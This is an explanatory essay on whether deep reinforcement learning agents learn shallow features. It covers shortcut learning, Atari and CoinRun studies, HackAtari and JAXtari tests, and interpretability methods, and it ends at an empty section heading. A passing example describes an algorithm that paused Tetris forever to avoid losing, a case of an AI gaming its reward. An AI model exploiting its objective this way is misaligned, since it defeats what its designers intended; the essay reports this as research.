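# Are the features learned by deep reinforcement learning shallow? How to test what a policy network has learned

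## What a policy network learns, and what a shallow feature is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward and less likely to repeat those that lead to punishment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such networks have learned to play Go, Dota and Atari games and to control robots.

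A high score shows that a network has learned something that works in the game it trained on, but not what it has learned. The network may compute the things that matter, such as where a ball is heading. It may instead rely on a cue that merely accompanied them in training, or it may have memorised its training levels. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) examined a network that played Atari games well and judged its features to be "extremely shallow". Researchers still dispute whether this is true of such networks in general, partly because "shallow" has several meanings.

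### From an observation to an action

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, a full or partial view of its world's state, and picks an action. The world then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

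A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and gives a probability for each action. The program then draws the next action from those probabilities. Many networks have a second output, the value function, which estimates the total future reward from the current state, discounted over time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance.

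*Understanding RL Vision* studies a typical example, an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. Its network receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory of earlier images. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a single value. Since the coin is the only reward, the value amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing the level.

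Five convolutional layers process the image. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes one number at each position. The number is large where the patch under the filter matches the filter's pattern. The layer uses the same filter at every position, so it can detect a coin-coloured patch anywhere in the image. Each filter produces its own map of numbers, called a channel, and the next layer applies its filters to those maps. The numbers the network computes between the image and the output are called its activations.

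A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and represents in its activations. Sometimes a single unit or channel represents a feature. *Zoom In*, an article on studying the insides of neural networks, describes features more generally as corresponding to directions, meaning weighted sums of the units in a layer. The CoinRun researchers found directions in the third convolutional layer for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and platform edges. They had much more trouble finding features they could interpret in the other layers.

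### What the reward leaves open

Training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the expected return. In OpenAI's notation, written here for a finite set of possible trajectories (sequences τ of states and actions), the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ P(τ|π) R(τ), where P(τ|π) = ρ₀(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ).

Here R(τ) is the return of a trajectory, ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The network enters the formula only through π(aₜ|sₜ), the probability of each action in each state. The features used to compute that probability do not appear, so reward selects for behaviour, and any features that produce the same behaviour earn the same reward.

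Suppose an agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, and the coin always lies in cell 10. Policy A goes right until it meets the wall. Policy B goes to the coin. Policy C presses "right" five times and stops. All three collect the coin every time.

Now change the corridor, without any further training:

| Policy | Training corridor | Coin at random on the other nine cells | Twelve cells, coin at the end |
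| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: right until the wall | 100% | 5 of 9 cases | succeeds |
| B: to the coin | 100% | 9 of 9 cases | succeeds |
| C: right five times | 100% | 5 of 9 cases | fails |

When the coin is on a random cell, A and C pick it up only if it is in cells 6 to 10. In the longer corridor, C stops at cell 10, two cells short of the coin. Both tests are needed to distinguish all three policies, because A and C behave the same when the coin is moved, and A and B behave the same when the corridor is longer.

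The value function is just as ambiguous. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, in cell 5 and rises to 1 in cell 9. A network could compute these values from the distance to the wall, the distance to the coin or the number of presses left.

In general, if two policies give the same action probabilities in every state that training produces (for C, the state has to include the number of steps taken), then each trajectory has the same probability under both, so by the formula J is the same. Measuring the training return more carefully will not distinguish them. Outside reinforcement learning, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) similarly reports that predictors which do equally well on held-out data from the training domain can behave very differently in deployment. Its examples range from medical imaging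 to genomics.

A and B no longer earn the same reward if the training data contains exceptions. Suppose the coin lies in cell 10 in 90% of training episodes and in one of the other eight free cells, at random, in the rest. B still scores 100%, while A finds the coin in half of the exceptional episodes and scores 95%. Whether training responds to this small difference is an empirical question. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents learned to choose tools by superficial cues in the prompt rather than by what the task needed, and that this habit largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. The datasets were synthetic and controlled, so the 80% threshold probably does not carry over to other tasks.

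An agent's own policy can also create such a correlation, as Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits*. Their agent walks through a T-shaped maze to a green or a purple goal. A signal visible only at the start gives the colour of the correct goal. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. To predict its reward, the agent generally needs to know both the signal and its present location. But once it always takes one path for green and another for purple, the location alone is enough, because the agent is on the green path only if it saw green. Suau and colleagues then tested the trained agents in a version of the maze where a patch of ice pushed them from one path to the other. Performance dropped, because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. They could have reached the same positions after the same signals in the original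 maze, but they had stopped doing so. The follow-up *Breaking Habits* (2025) separates this "out-of-trajectory" failure from the more familiar kind, in which the rewards, observations or dynamics themselves change.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

In the most common meaning of "shallow", the network relies on a cue that merely correlates with the relevant variable. Policy A, which uses the wall as a cue for the coin, is an example. A real example comes from the Atari game Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Ordinary play does not expose this dependence, because an agent can have it and still play well. *Better Decisions through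 the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes one such Pong agent that reaches the maximum score. The term "shallow feature" uses this meaning of "shallow" and refers to a feature that earns reward in training only because it correlates with what matters in the task.

Other writers use "shallow" to mean that a policy has memorised a sequence, as policy C has. The policy's success then depends on having met the particular levels or action sequences before, and "memorisation" is the clearer word for this. The two kinds of shallowness can occur together, and Annasamy and Sycara's assessment of their network included both. They suspected that it had memorised object positions, and they saw it repeat action sequences from training. They also complained that it did not model how objects interact.

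That complaint suggests another meaning of "shallow", which is relying on a heuristic that does not represent consequences. Policy B is shallow in this way, although it passed every test in the table. "If the coin is to the right, press right" involves no prediction of what happens next, so if someone dug a pit between the agent and the coin, B would walk into it. The criteria for emergent planning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) include internal representations of consequences several steps ahead, and the revision of a plan when the current route turns out to be infeasible or inferior. A network can therefore use exactly the right features and still not look ahead, and evidence against one kind of shallowness is only weak evidence against the others.

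Engineers also call a network shallow when it has few layers, but that is a separate meaning from the one used here. OpenAI's introductory example of a policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. A network that size could easily compute the direction of the coin in the corridor, and a network with a hundred layers could just as easily respond to the wall.

### What counts as a shortcut

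*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. A standard fully connected network learned to use location, and its performance fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted the class.

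The data did not determine which feature the network would learn. It learned location because of what machine learning researchers call inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from learning this shortcut.

They distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, whereas a shortcut works on both and fails only on examples of a different kind. Suppose the training corridors had been 8 to 12 cells long, chosen at random, with the coin always at the far end. Policy C would miss the coin in the two longest corridors and earn less reward. Policy A would still score 100%, both in the training corridors and in new ones made the same way.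 Procedural generation, which makes each level at random from rules, therefore discourages memorisation but doesn't remove a correlation that the rules build into every level. CoinRun has such a correlation, which researchers have exposed by moving the coin.

The definition also depends on what the designer wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that people can disagree about which solution is the intended one. If the corridor's designer had wanted an agent that runs to the far wall, and had put the coin there only as an inducement, A would be the intended rule and B the shortcut. In reinforcement learning the reward usually settles which rule is intended, but rewards can be faulty too. Geirhos and colleagues count among their shortcuts an algorithm that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Closing that kind of loophole in the reward is a separate problem, because policies A and C are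 shortcuts even under a sound reward.

When the evidence is inconclusive, Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology called Morgan's Canon. Under this rule, researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. This seems a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it cannot replace a test. The rule is also less helpful for choosing among low-level explanations, because it is unclear, for example, whether counting to five is simpler than detecting a wall.

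### How researchers look for the difference

A saliency map, which shows the parts of the observation that most affect the network's output, is misleading in Pong. Blüml and colleagues report that the map highlights the ball and both paddles, as it would for an agent that tracks the ball properly. The argument therefore relies mostly on four other kinds of test.

An altered task, or out-of-distribution test, runs the trained network without further training in situations that did not occur during training. Blüml and colleagues prefer task simplifications, which are changes that do not make the game harder for a person who has learned it. If the altered game is harder, a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty.

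A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property of the situation, such as whether the coin is to the left, from the network's activations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this a standard method for measuring what a network has learned. But *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) cautions that the probe's accuracy alone does not identify the mechanism the network uses.

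An intervention sets, adds to or swaps a network's activations and measures how behaviour changes. Ablation is an intervention that removes a part or direction of the network. In a closely related experiment, researchers edited a CoinRun agent's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, and the agent then ran into far more of them.

A reconstruction test rebuilds the input, the activations or the policy from a proposed set of features and measures how much is lost. For example, Annasamy and Sycara trained a decoder to turn their network's internal codes back into game images and checked how often those images indicated the action the agent took.

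Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability (the study of the computations inside trained networks), asked how much reinforcement learning agents model their environment and how much they are a bundle of learned heuristics. There are four main views. The most sceptical is that the features are shallow and that agents get high scores by using cues and memorised fragments. The second is that features become more general as the training levels become more varied. The third is that networks can learn to plan, which is supported by work on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The fourth, suggested by research on board games, is that a single network can contain both real look-ahead and crude heuristics.

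## The case that the features are shallow

Sceptics accept that the agents play well, but argue that an agent trained on one game needs only cues that correlate with reward in that game, and that training tends to find these cues before anything better. If so, a high score is poor evidence that a network has learned about balls, walls or enemies. Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from Atari games, where researchers first made the opposite claim.

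### The 2015 claim and the first doubts

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described the deep Q-network, or DQN. A DQN estimates the return that would follow each possible action, rather than outputting action probabilities, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained a separate network on each of 49 Atari games, using only the screen images and the score. In most of the games, the agent reached at least 75% of a human tester's score.

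Mnih and colleagues wrote that an agent facing realistic problems has to turn complex sensory input into a compact description of its surroundings, and then apply what it has learned to situations it has not met before. The sentence describes the task, but they presented DQN as an agent that had managed it. They ran each network only on the game it was trained on, so the new situations it met were all within that game. Blüml and colleagues later quoted the passage as the claim to test.

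Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that DQN's architecture contains a good deal of knowledge about Atari games before training starts. Its success therefore need not mean that it discovered insightful features of each game. Its convolutional layers can detect a pattern anywhere on the screen, and its input includes the four most recent images, which reveal short-range movement. Its small filters suit the little patches of pixels that make up objects in early video games.

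Liang and colleagues wrote these properties into a fixed list of features by hand and gave the list to a linear learner. Such a learner estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) is the list of feature values for state s and action a, and θ is the list of weights. Training changes the weights but never the features.

The first feature set is a crude description of the screen, which is divided into 16 by 14 tiles. For each tile and each of 128 colours, one feature records whether the colour is present, which makes 28,672 features. The next set, B-PROS, adds a feature for every pair of colours at every offset, bringing the total to about 6.9 million. One such feature records whether a yellow pixel appears three tiles below a red one anywhere on the screen. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The best of four older feature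 sets averaged −19.2, while B-PROS averaged 4.9, a win by about five points. B-PROS beat all four older sets in 41 of 53 games.

B-PROS contains no information about movement, so Liang and colleagues added offsets between the current screen and the screen five frames earlier. Their last feature set, Blob-PROST, replaces tiles with "blobs", patches of touching pixels of the same colour. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives its size as 114,702,400 features, of which any one game produces only a small fraction. Liang and colleagues report that Blob-PROST performed competitively with DQN. They concluded that the general form of DQN's features may in many cases matter more than the specific features it learns.

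The linear learner could not invent features, yet its scores were comparable to DQN's, so a high score alone doesn't show that a system has learned insightful features. The result doesn't show what DQN computes, however. "Shallow" in the paper's title refers to the absence of layers, and a shallow learner can still use good features, such as the position of the ball relative to the paddle in Pong.

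A more direct challenge came when researchers began to change the games. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained A3C, a DeepMind successor to DQN, on ordinary Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They then tested the agent, without further training, on variations of the game, including one with the paddle slightly higher and another with an extra wall in the middle of the screen. A3C's scores fell sharply. Their own system, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and uses them to plan, kept much more of its score. It had an advantage because it received objects instead of raw pixels, but A3C remained far behind even when they gave it object information too.

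The psychologist Gary Marcus took up these results in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), where he argued that DeepMind's Breakout agent does not understand what a tunnel or a wall is, and has only learned contingencies for particular scenarios. The agent had become famous for digging a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and destroyed many bricks. Admirers said the agent had realised that a tunnel was the best technique. Marcus compared this description to what animal psychologists call overattribution, which means crediting an animal with more than its behaviour warrants.

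Kansky and colleagues' experiments support part of Marcus's claim. They show that A3C's ability to return the ball depended on the paddle being at its usual height, which is hard to reconcile with a general understanding of paddles. They provide less evidence about tunnels, because an agent that misses the ball never gets the chance to use one, and because the agent known for tunnelling was a DQN, not A3C. A better test of his claim would use a wall with a tunnel already open in an unusual place and a paddle the agent can still use.

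### How an agent can win at Pong by watching its opponent

The Breakout variations exposed a failure but not the cue behind it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) identified such a cue in Pong.

To return the ball, the agent has to move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent that matches its paddle's height to the opponent's will usually be in the right place and will collect the same reward as an agent that follows the ball. Training may favour the opponent's paddle as a cue because it is larger than the ball and never leaves its column, which may make it easier to detect, but this is only a guess.

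Suppose heights run from 0 to 100, and the opponent returns the ball from height 50 on a path that reaches the agent's side at height 20. In the ordinary game, the opponent follows the ball down to about 20, so copying it works. If the opponent instead stands still after each return, an agent that copies it waits at 50 and misses the ball at 20. This version is easier for a person, because the opponent is often out of position for the next shot.

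Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on this variation and on another in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. The ordinary deep agents used the same kind of convolutional network as DQN, with four black-and-white images as input, and scored highly in normal Pong. Their saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for each action. But when the opponent was hidden, such an agent failed even to catch the ball. Hiding the paddle produces images unlike any in training, which might explain some of that failure. The version with the motionless opponent largely avoids this problem because every object stays on the screen.

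The same researchers also built agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents receive a list of objects with their coordinates, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. An expert can delete a relation before training. When the researchers removed the distance between the two paddles, the agent had to rely on the ball, which corrected its play in the altered games. The agents had the ball's exact position from the start, so a failure to detect the ball cannot explain their earlier reliance on the opponent's paddle.

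Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, meaning that the agent optimises a side-goal that coincided with the intended goal during training. That label seems stronger than the evidence requires. An agent that copies the opponent's paddle may still aim only to score points but use a poor guide to where the ball is. The term "shortcut" fits whether or not the agent has a different goal.

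The discovery also complicates Liang and colleagues' earlier result. B-PROS has features for the offset between the two paddles as well as the offset between paddle and ball, so its victory at Pong does not show which of them the linear learner used.

### HackAtari and the comparison with people

One cue in one game could be an isolated case. Looking for others meant altering many games, but Atari games come as compiled programs that are hard to edit. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the console's memory while a game runs. An Atari 2600 keeps the changing state of a game, such as the positions of moving objects, in 128 bytes of memory, and HackAtari overwrites selected bytes. For instance, if it keeps writing the same value into the byte for the opponent's vertical position, the opponent stays still while the rest of the game continues as usual.

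HackAtari can change only what is in memory, so its changes mostly switch things off. In Kangaroo, a game about climbing through a building to rescue a baby kangaroo, it can stop the monkeys from appearing but cannot move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program.

That limitation suited the larger study by Blüml and colleagues, which simplified games, whereas most earlier robustness tests had made them harder. Its appendix lists 32 variations on 17 games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one variation stops the traffic. A player who has learned to cross between moving cars should find this trivial, but the study's project page lists it, along with Pong against an easier opponent, as a task at which agents fail.

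The researchers trained agents on the original games with several standard algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. PPO improves a policy in small, limited steps, while IMPALA trains one network on experience from many copies of the game running in parallel. The researchers then ran the trained agents on the variations without further training. Performance dropped sharply across the algorithms, so a quirk of one training method is unlikely to be the cause.

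People also played 15 of the games, first the original and then the variation. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 people who finished, although one passage of the paper puts the number at 134. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, while IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. The agents could not improve with practice because the researchers had frozen their weights. But this difference does not explain why the agents got so much worse at games that should have been easier.

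People also did worse on the altered version of MsPacman, a maze game. So at least one of the "simplifications" may not have made the game simpler, or may have left fewer points to collect, and an agent's drop in score there is little evidence of shortcuts. Testing people was useful because, without them, the claim that a variation is easier rests on the designers' intuition.

Another reply is that IMPALA remained above human level on average even in the altered games. This is compatible with a large loss, since an agent that starts with five times the human score and loses 60% of it still has twice the human score. The reply counts against the paper's title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, if the title is read as a claim about how well the agents play, but not against the narrower claim that much of their skill depended on details of the original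 game that a person wouldn't need.

The losses were also uneven. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6 in the altered Pong, so this agent seems to have depended rather little on the opponent's paddle, the sceptics' best-understood example. Pong's correlation makes the shortcut available to every agent, but some training methods evidently lead to much heavier use of it than others. The claim that "deep agents play Pong by watching the opponent" is therefore too general.

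Blüml and colleagues tested agents that work from objects instead of raw images, and those agents also failed on simplifications. Together with the readable Pong agents, this suggests that much of the problem comes from which relations training rewards, and not only from convolutional layers failing to isolate the ball. An agent given a list of objects doesn't have to find the ball in an image, but in ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle is still just as useful to it.

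The most serious reply is that each agent had trained on a single, unvarying game, whereas a person who sees Freeway with the traffic stopped has crossed real roads. Nothing in the original game distinguishes the aspects of Freeway that matter from those that merely happen to be constant. The sceptics can answer that this is their point, since researchers ordinarily train Atari agents this way and the agents' reputation is based on the results. But the conclusion then covers only networks trained this way, and gives no reason to expect the same features in a network trained on varied levels.

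The study is also, as its project page indicates, a preprint that its authors presented at two workshops in 2025.

### Sensitivities that no person would share

A person could use the opponent's paddle as a cue and explain why it works, but Ezgi Korkmaz has presented evidence that networks also respond to image patterns that no human player would notice.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) studies agents that play Atari games. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment, here a game. The experiments use adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image too small to matter to a person but calculated to make the network choose a different action. One can think of such a change as a direction in the space of possible images. Korkmaz computed a direction from a single state and added it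 to the images in other states, including states of other games with networks trained on those games. Korkmaz compared this with adding random noise of the same size.

Random noise did little harm, but changes along the calculated directions did far more, even in games other than the one the directions came from. Korkmaz concluded that high-sensitivity directions are correlated across games, and argued that this supports the hypothesis that the networks share "non-robust features". These are patterns that help a network during training but can be destroyed or reversed by tiny changes to the image.

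If the hypothesis is right, the sceptics' case becomes broader. Removing the opponent's paddle from Pong would deal with one shortcut, but the network would still depend on features that a person could not name or anticipate when designing a variation. Some of what a network learns in one game would also have more to do with how Atari images look in general than with that game's objects.

However, a network's sensitivity to a direction may not show that it has learned a shallow feature. A shallow feature must, by definition, have helped the network earn reward, and a direction that disrupts the network may not have done so. The networks in such comparisons also tend to share an architecture and image preprocessing, which could give them common weaknesses whatever the games contain. The result is good evidence that trained agents respond to things people ignore, but weaker evidence that their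 successful play depends on those things.

### Editable games

HackAtari could do little more than switch parts of a game off. Several of its creators, working with others, have since published a replacement, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit them directly. Researchers can now move Kangaroo's ladders, replace an object's picture with another, change the strength of gravity or turn a bonus into a penalty.

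For their main test they trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, for 10 million steps each and with three random seeds, and ran them on the modified versions without further training. To compare games with different scoring systems, they used a measure from the HackAtari study called performance change:

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|.

S is the agent's score, R is the score of an agent that acts at random, and the subscripts mark the modified and the original game. Subtracting the random score accounts for any change in how many points an agent can get by chance. Suppose an agent scores 110 in the original game, where random play gets 10, and 60 in the modified game, where random play gets 20. Its advantage over random play falls from 100 to 40, so PC is −0.6. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent does no better than random play.

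PC was negative for most combinations of game and modification, and improvements were rare. As in the earlier study, the agents scored lower on simplified games. On several games, their scores fell when only the appearance of objects changed and the gameplay stayed the same. This extends the sceptics' case, because HackAtari's best-known examples change how something behaves. If an agent fails because an object looks different, its rule for playing depends on the object's appearance as well as on what the object does.

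The overall figures need some care, because they pool very different modifications. Delfosse and colleagues themselves warn that some modifications may change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. A few examples from their library illustrate how much this matters:

| Game | Modification | Could a good player keep the old score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | A frog replaces the chicken | Yes, since only the picture changes |
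| Breakout | The paddle is always large | Yes, and more easily than before |
| Enduro (a car race) | The other cars disappear | No, since the aim is to overtake them |
| Asteroids | Shooting brings a penalty | No, since shooting is how the player clears the asteroids |

A drop in the first two games is evidence of a shortcut, but drops in Enduro and Asteroids have other explanations. Even a perfect driver would score badly in Enduro without opponents. In the altered Asteroids, an agent that keeps shooting is doing what its training rewarded. It cannot detect that the rules have changed until the penalties arrive, and it cannot learn from them because its weights are frozen. Subtracting the random score does not solve these problems, because it does not account for how much good play could earn in the altered game.

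In Kangaroo, agents tend to stay on the first floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing to the baby. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents in *JAXtari* pick up the same habit as agents in the original game. The habit alone is not evidence of shallow features, because punching monkeys earns points. An agent that does it is following the reward it received, even if the game's designers hoped players would rescue the baby.

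Delfosse and colleagues do not expect an agent trained on the original Atari games to play their rewritten versions directly, because small differences in implementation can make it fail. For a person, the two versions are meant to be the same game. They present this as background knowledge about deep agents, not as a result, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. But it may be as telling as the scores, because it indicates how little variation researchers in this field expect their agents to tolerate.

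Much of the recent evidence for this view comes from one circle of researchers. Delfosse and Kersting, who both worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, helped write the Pong study, both HackAtari papers and *JAXtari*, so *JAXtari* is not an independent replication. The code is public, so others can check the work fairly easily.

The new software is also fast. Training from images for 100 million steps takes an average of 32 minutes on a single graphics processor. This speed makes it practical to vary colours, speeds and rules throughout training, which Delfosse and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce shortcuts. But their robustness results all come from agents trained on one unmodified version of each game.

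## The case that features are as general as the training levels are varied

The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from agents trained on a single unchanging game, and a rival view holds that this explains their results. If the levels vary enough, narrow cues fail on many of them, so training should favour features that work on every level. Jacob Hilton and colleagues stated this view most precisely in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), the study of a CoinRun agent described earlier.

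### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun because researchers usually tested agents on their training levels. Each episode starts at the far left of a level and ends when the agent hits an obstacle, takes the coin at the far right or reaches 1,000 steps. A number called the seed determines everything about a level, so a researcher can train an agent on exactly 500 levels and test it on others from the same generator.

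The researchers used PPO to train some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which each agent encountered about two million different levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap almost vanished for agents using the IMPALA network (98.0% of training levels against 97.8% of new ones).

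The choice of network also affected how well agents did on new levels. With 500 training levels, agents with the IMPALA network completed 80% of new levels, while agents with the smaller DQN network completed 71%. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, also helped. The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues also tested, agents trained on 16,000 mazes scored 99% on those mazes and 87% on new ones, and the gap closed only at around 100,000 training mazes.

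*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels raised the score on the training levels themselves. The researchers' explanation is that a varied set works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. If so, the agents were not just storing a separate solution for each level, because a solution stored for one level would not help with another.

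In one Procgen experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order in every episode and moved on only when they completed one, which roughly imitates Atari training. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general. Procgen agents trained on many levels did generalise, so the way Atari agents are trained probably explains much of their narrowness. However, a good score on new levels does not show which features the agent used.

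### Finding object detectors inside the network

Hilton and colleagues examined a network that had trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps and failed about one level in 200. It was a simplified version of the IMPALA network, with five convolutional layers instead of twelve. The simplification seems to have concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, whereas a deeper network might have spread them over several.

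Their main tool was attribution, which measures how much each activation contributes to an output, in this case the value function. Let A(x) be the third layer's activations for an image x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). One could multiply each activation by the slope of F at that point, but the slope may change as the activation grows from zero. The method of integrated gradients therefore averages the slope along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

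attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The attributions add up exactly to V(x) − F(0), the value in excess of what the network would output if all these activations were zero.

Suppose there are only two activations, a = 2 and b = 3, and F(a, b) = ab, so the output is 6. The slopes at that point are 3 for a and 2 for b. Multiplying each activation by its slope gives each an attribution of 6, for a total of 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slopes along the line from zero, which are 1.5 and 1, so each activation gets an attribution of 3 and the total equals the output. In CoinRun, a coin usually has positive attribution because it raises the estimated chance of success, and an enemy usually has negative attribution.

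This still leaves 32 channels at many positions in every image. To reduce them to a few features, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation. They computed attributions for a few thousand images and arranged them in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They then looked for an approximation

M ≈ WH,

in which no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each direction appears at each position. Since attributions can be negative, the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Most directions turned out to be close to a single channel.

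*Understanding RL Vision* labelled each direction by the image patches that activated it most, and later edits to the network's weights supported the labels that were tested. Factorising attributions as well as activations favours features that affect the value estimate over features that are merely active. But the labels are based on the strongest examples, so a direction labelled "buzzsaw" may also respond weakly to other things.

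### The diversity hypothesis

The layer with interpretable features detected objects, and CoinRun's generator randomises how objects are arranged. Hilton and colleagues suspected a connection and proposed the diversity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training varies enough at that level. Patches of colour are at a low level of abstraction, objects are at a middle level, and the rules by which objects interact are at a high level.

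The "only if" half assumes that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. If training is not diverse, a feature that fits the particular training levels gets as much reward as a general one, so training does not favor the general one. The researchers mean the "if" half loosely. They claim that diversity is usually what is missing, so adding it will very often be enough. But a generator could vary the clouds in the background endlessly without the network learning to detect them, because clouds do not matter to the task.

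To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven different numbers of levels and applied the same attribution method to each network. Two researchers then rated eight features per network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. Each average below covers the four combinations of network and rater.

| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, new levels | Features rated interpretable: average (range) |
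| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.96–99.97% | 62–64% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 99.8–99.9% | 67–68% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 73–75% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 99.5–99.7% | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 99.4–99.5% | 97–98% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99.5–99.6% | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.4–99.6% | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

The score on training levels hardly changes with the number of levels, so it doesn't show what the network has learned. When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps were left. Its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

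Scores on new levels look better than they are when compared with zero. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) argues for comparing them with the score of an agent that acts at random. In the easy setting of Procgen's CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points, random play averaged 3.28 on new levels, so it found the coin about a third of the time. This is only a rough guide to Hilton and colleagues' results, because they used an earlier version of the game. If random play scored similarly in that version, their agents with 100 training levels would be less than halfway from random play to near-perfect play.

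The ratings are the weak part of the experiment. For one of the networks with 100 training levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters did not see the number of training levels, but they could partly guess it, because the value estimate is smoother in a network that has memorised its levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge these problems, describe the results as "primarily illustrative" and call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

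The criteria are also somewhat circular. The raters marked a feature down if it made background objects relevant to the value, but reliance on irrelevant background is itself a reason to expect failure on new levels, so the ratings partly measured generality. Interpretability and generality also don't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the completion rate on new levels rises by about ten points, while the share of interpretable features does not rise. Still, the increase from about 14% to about 84% is large, and all four combinations of network and rater show a large increase between 1,000 and 100,000 levels, so rating errors alone probably don't explain it.

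### What stays shallow when the levels vary

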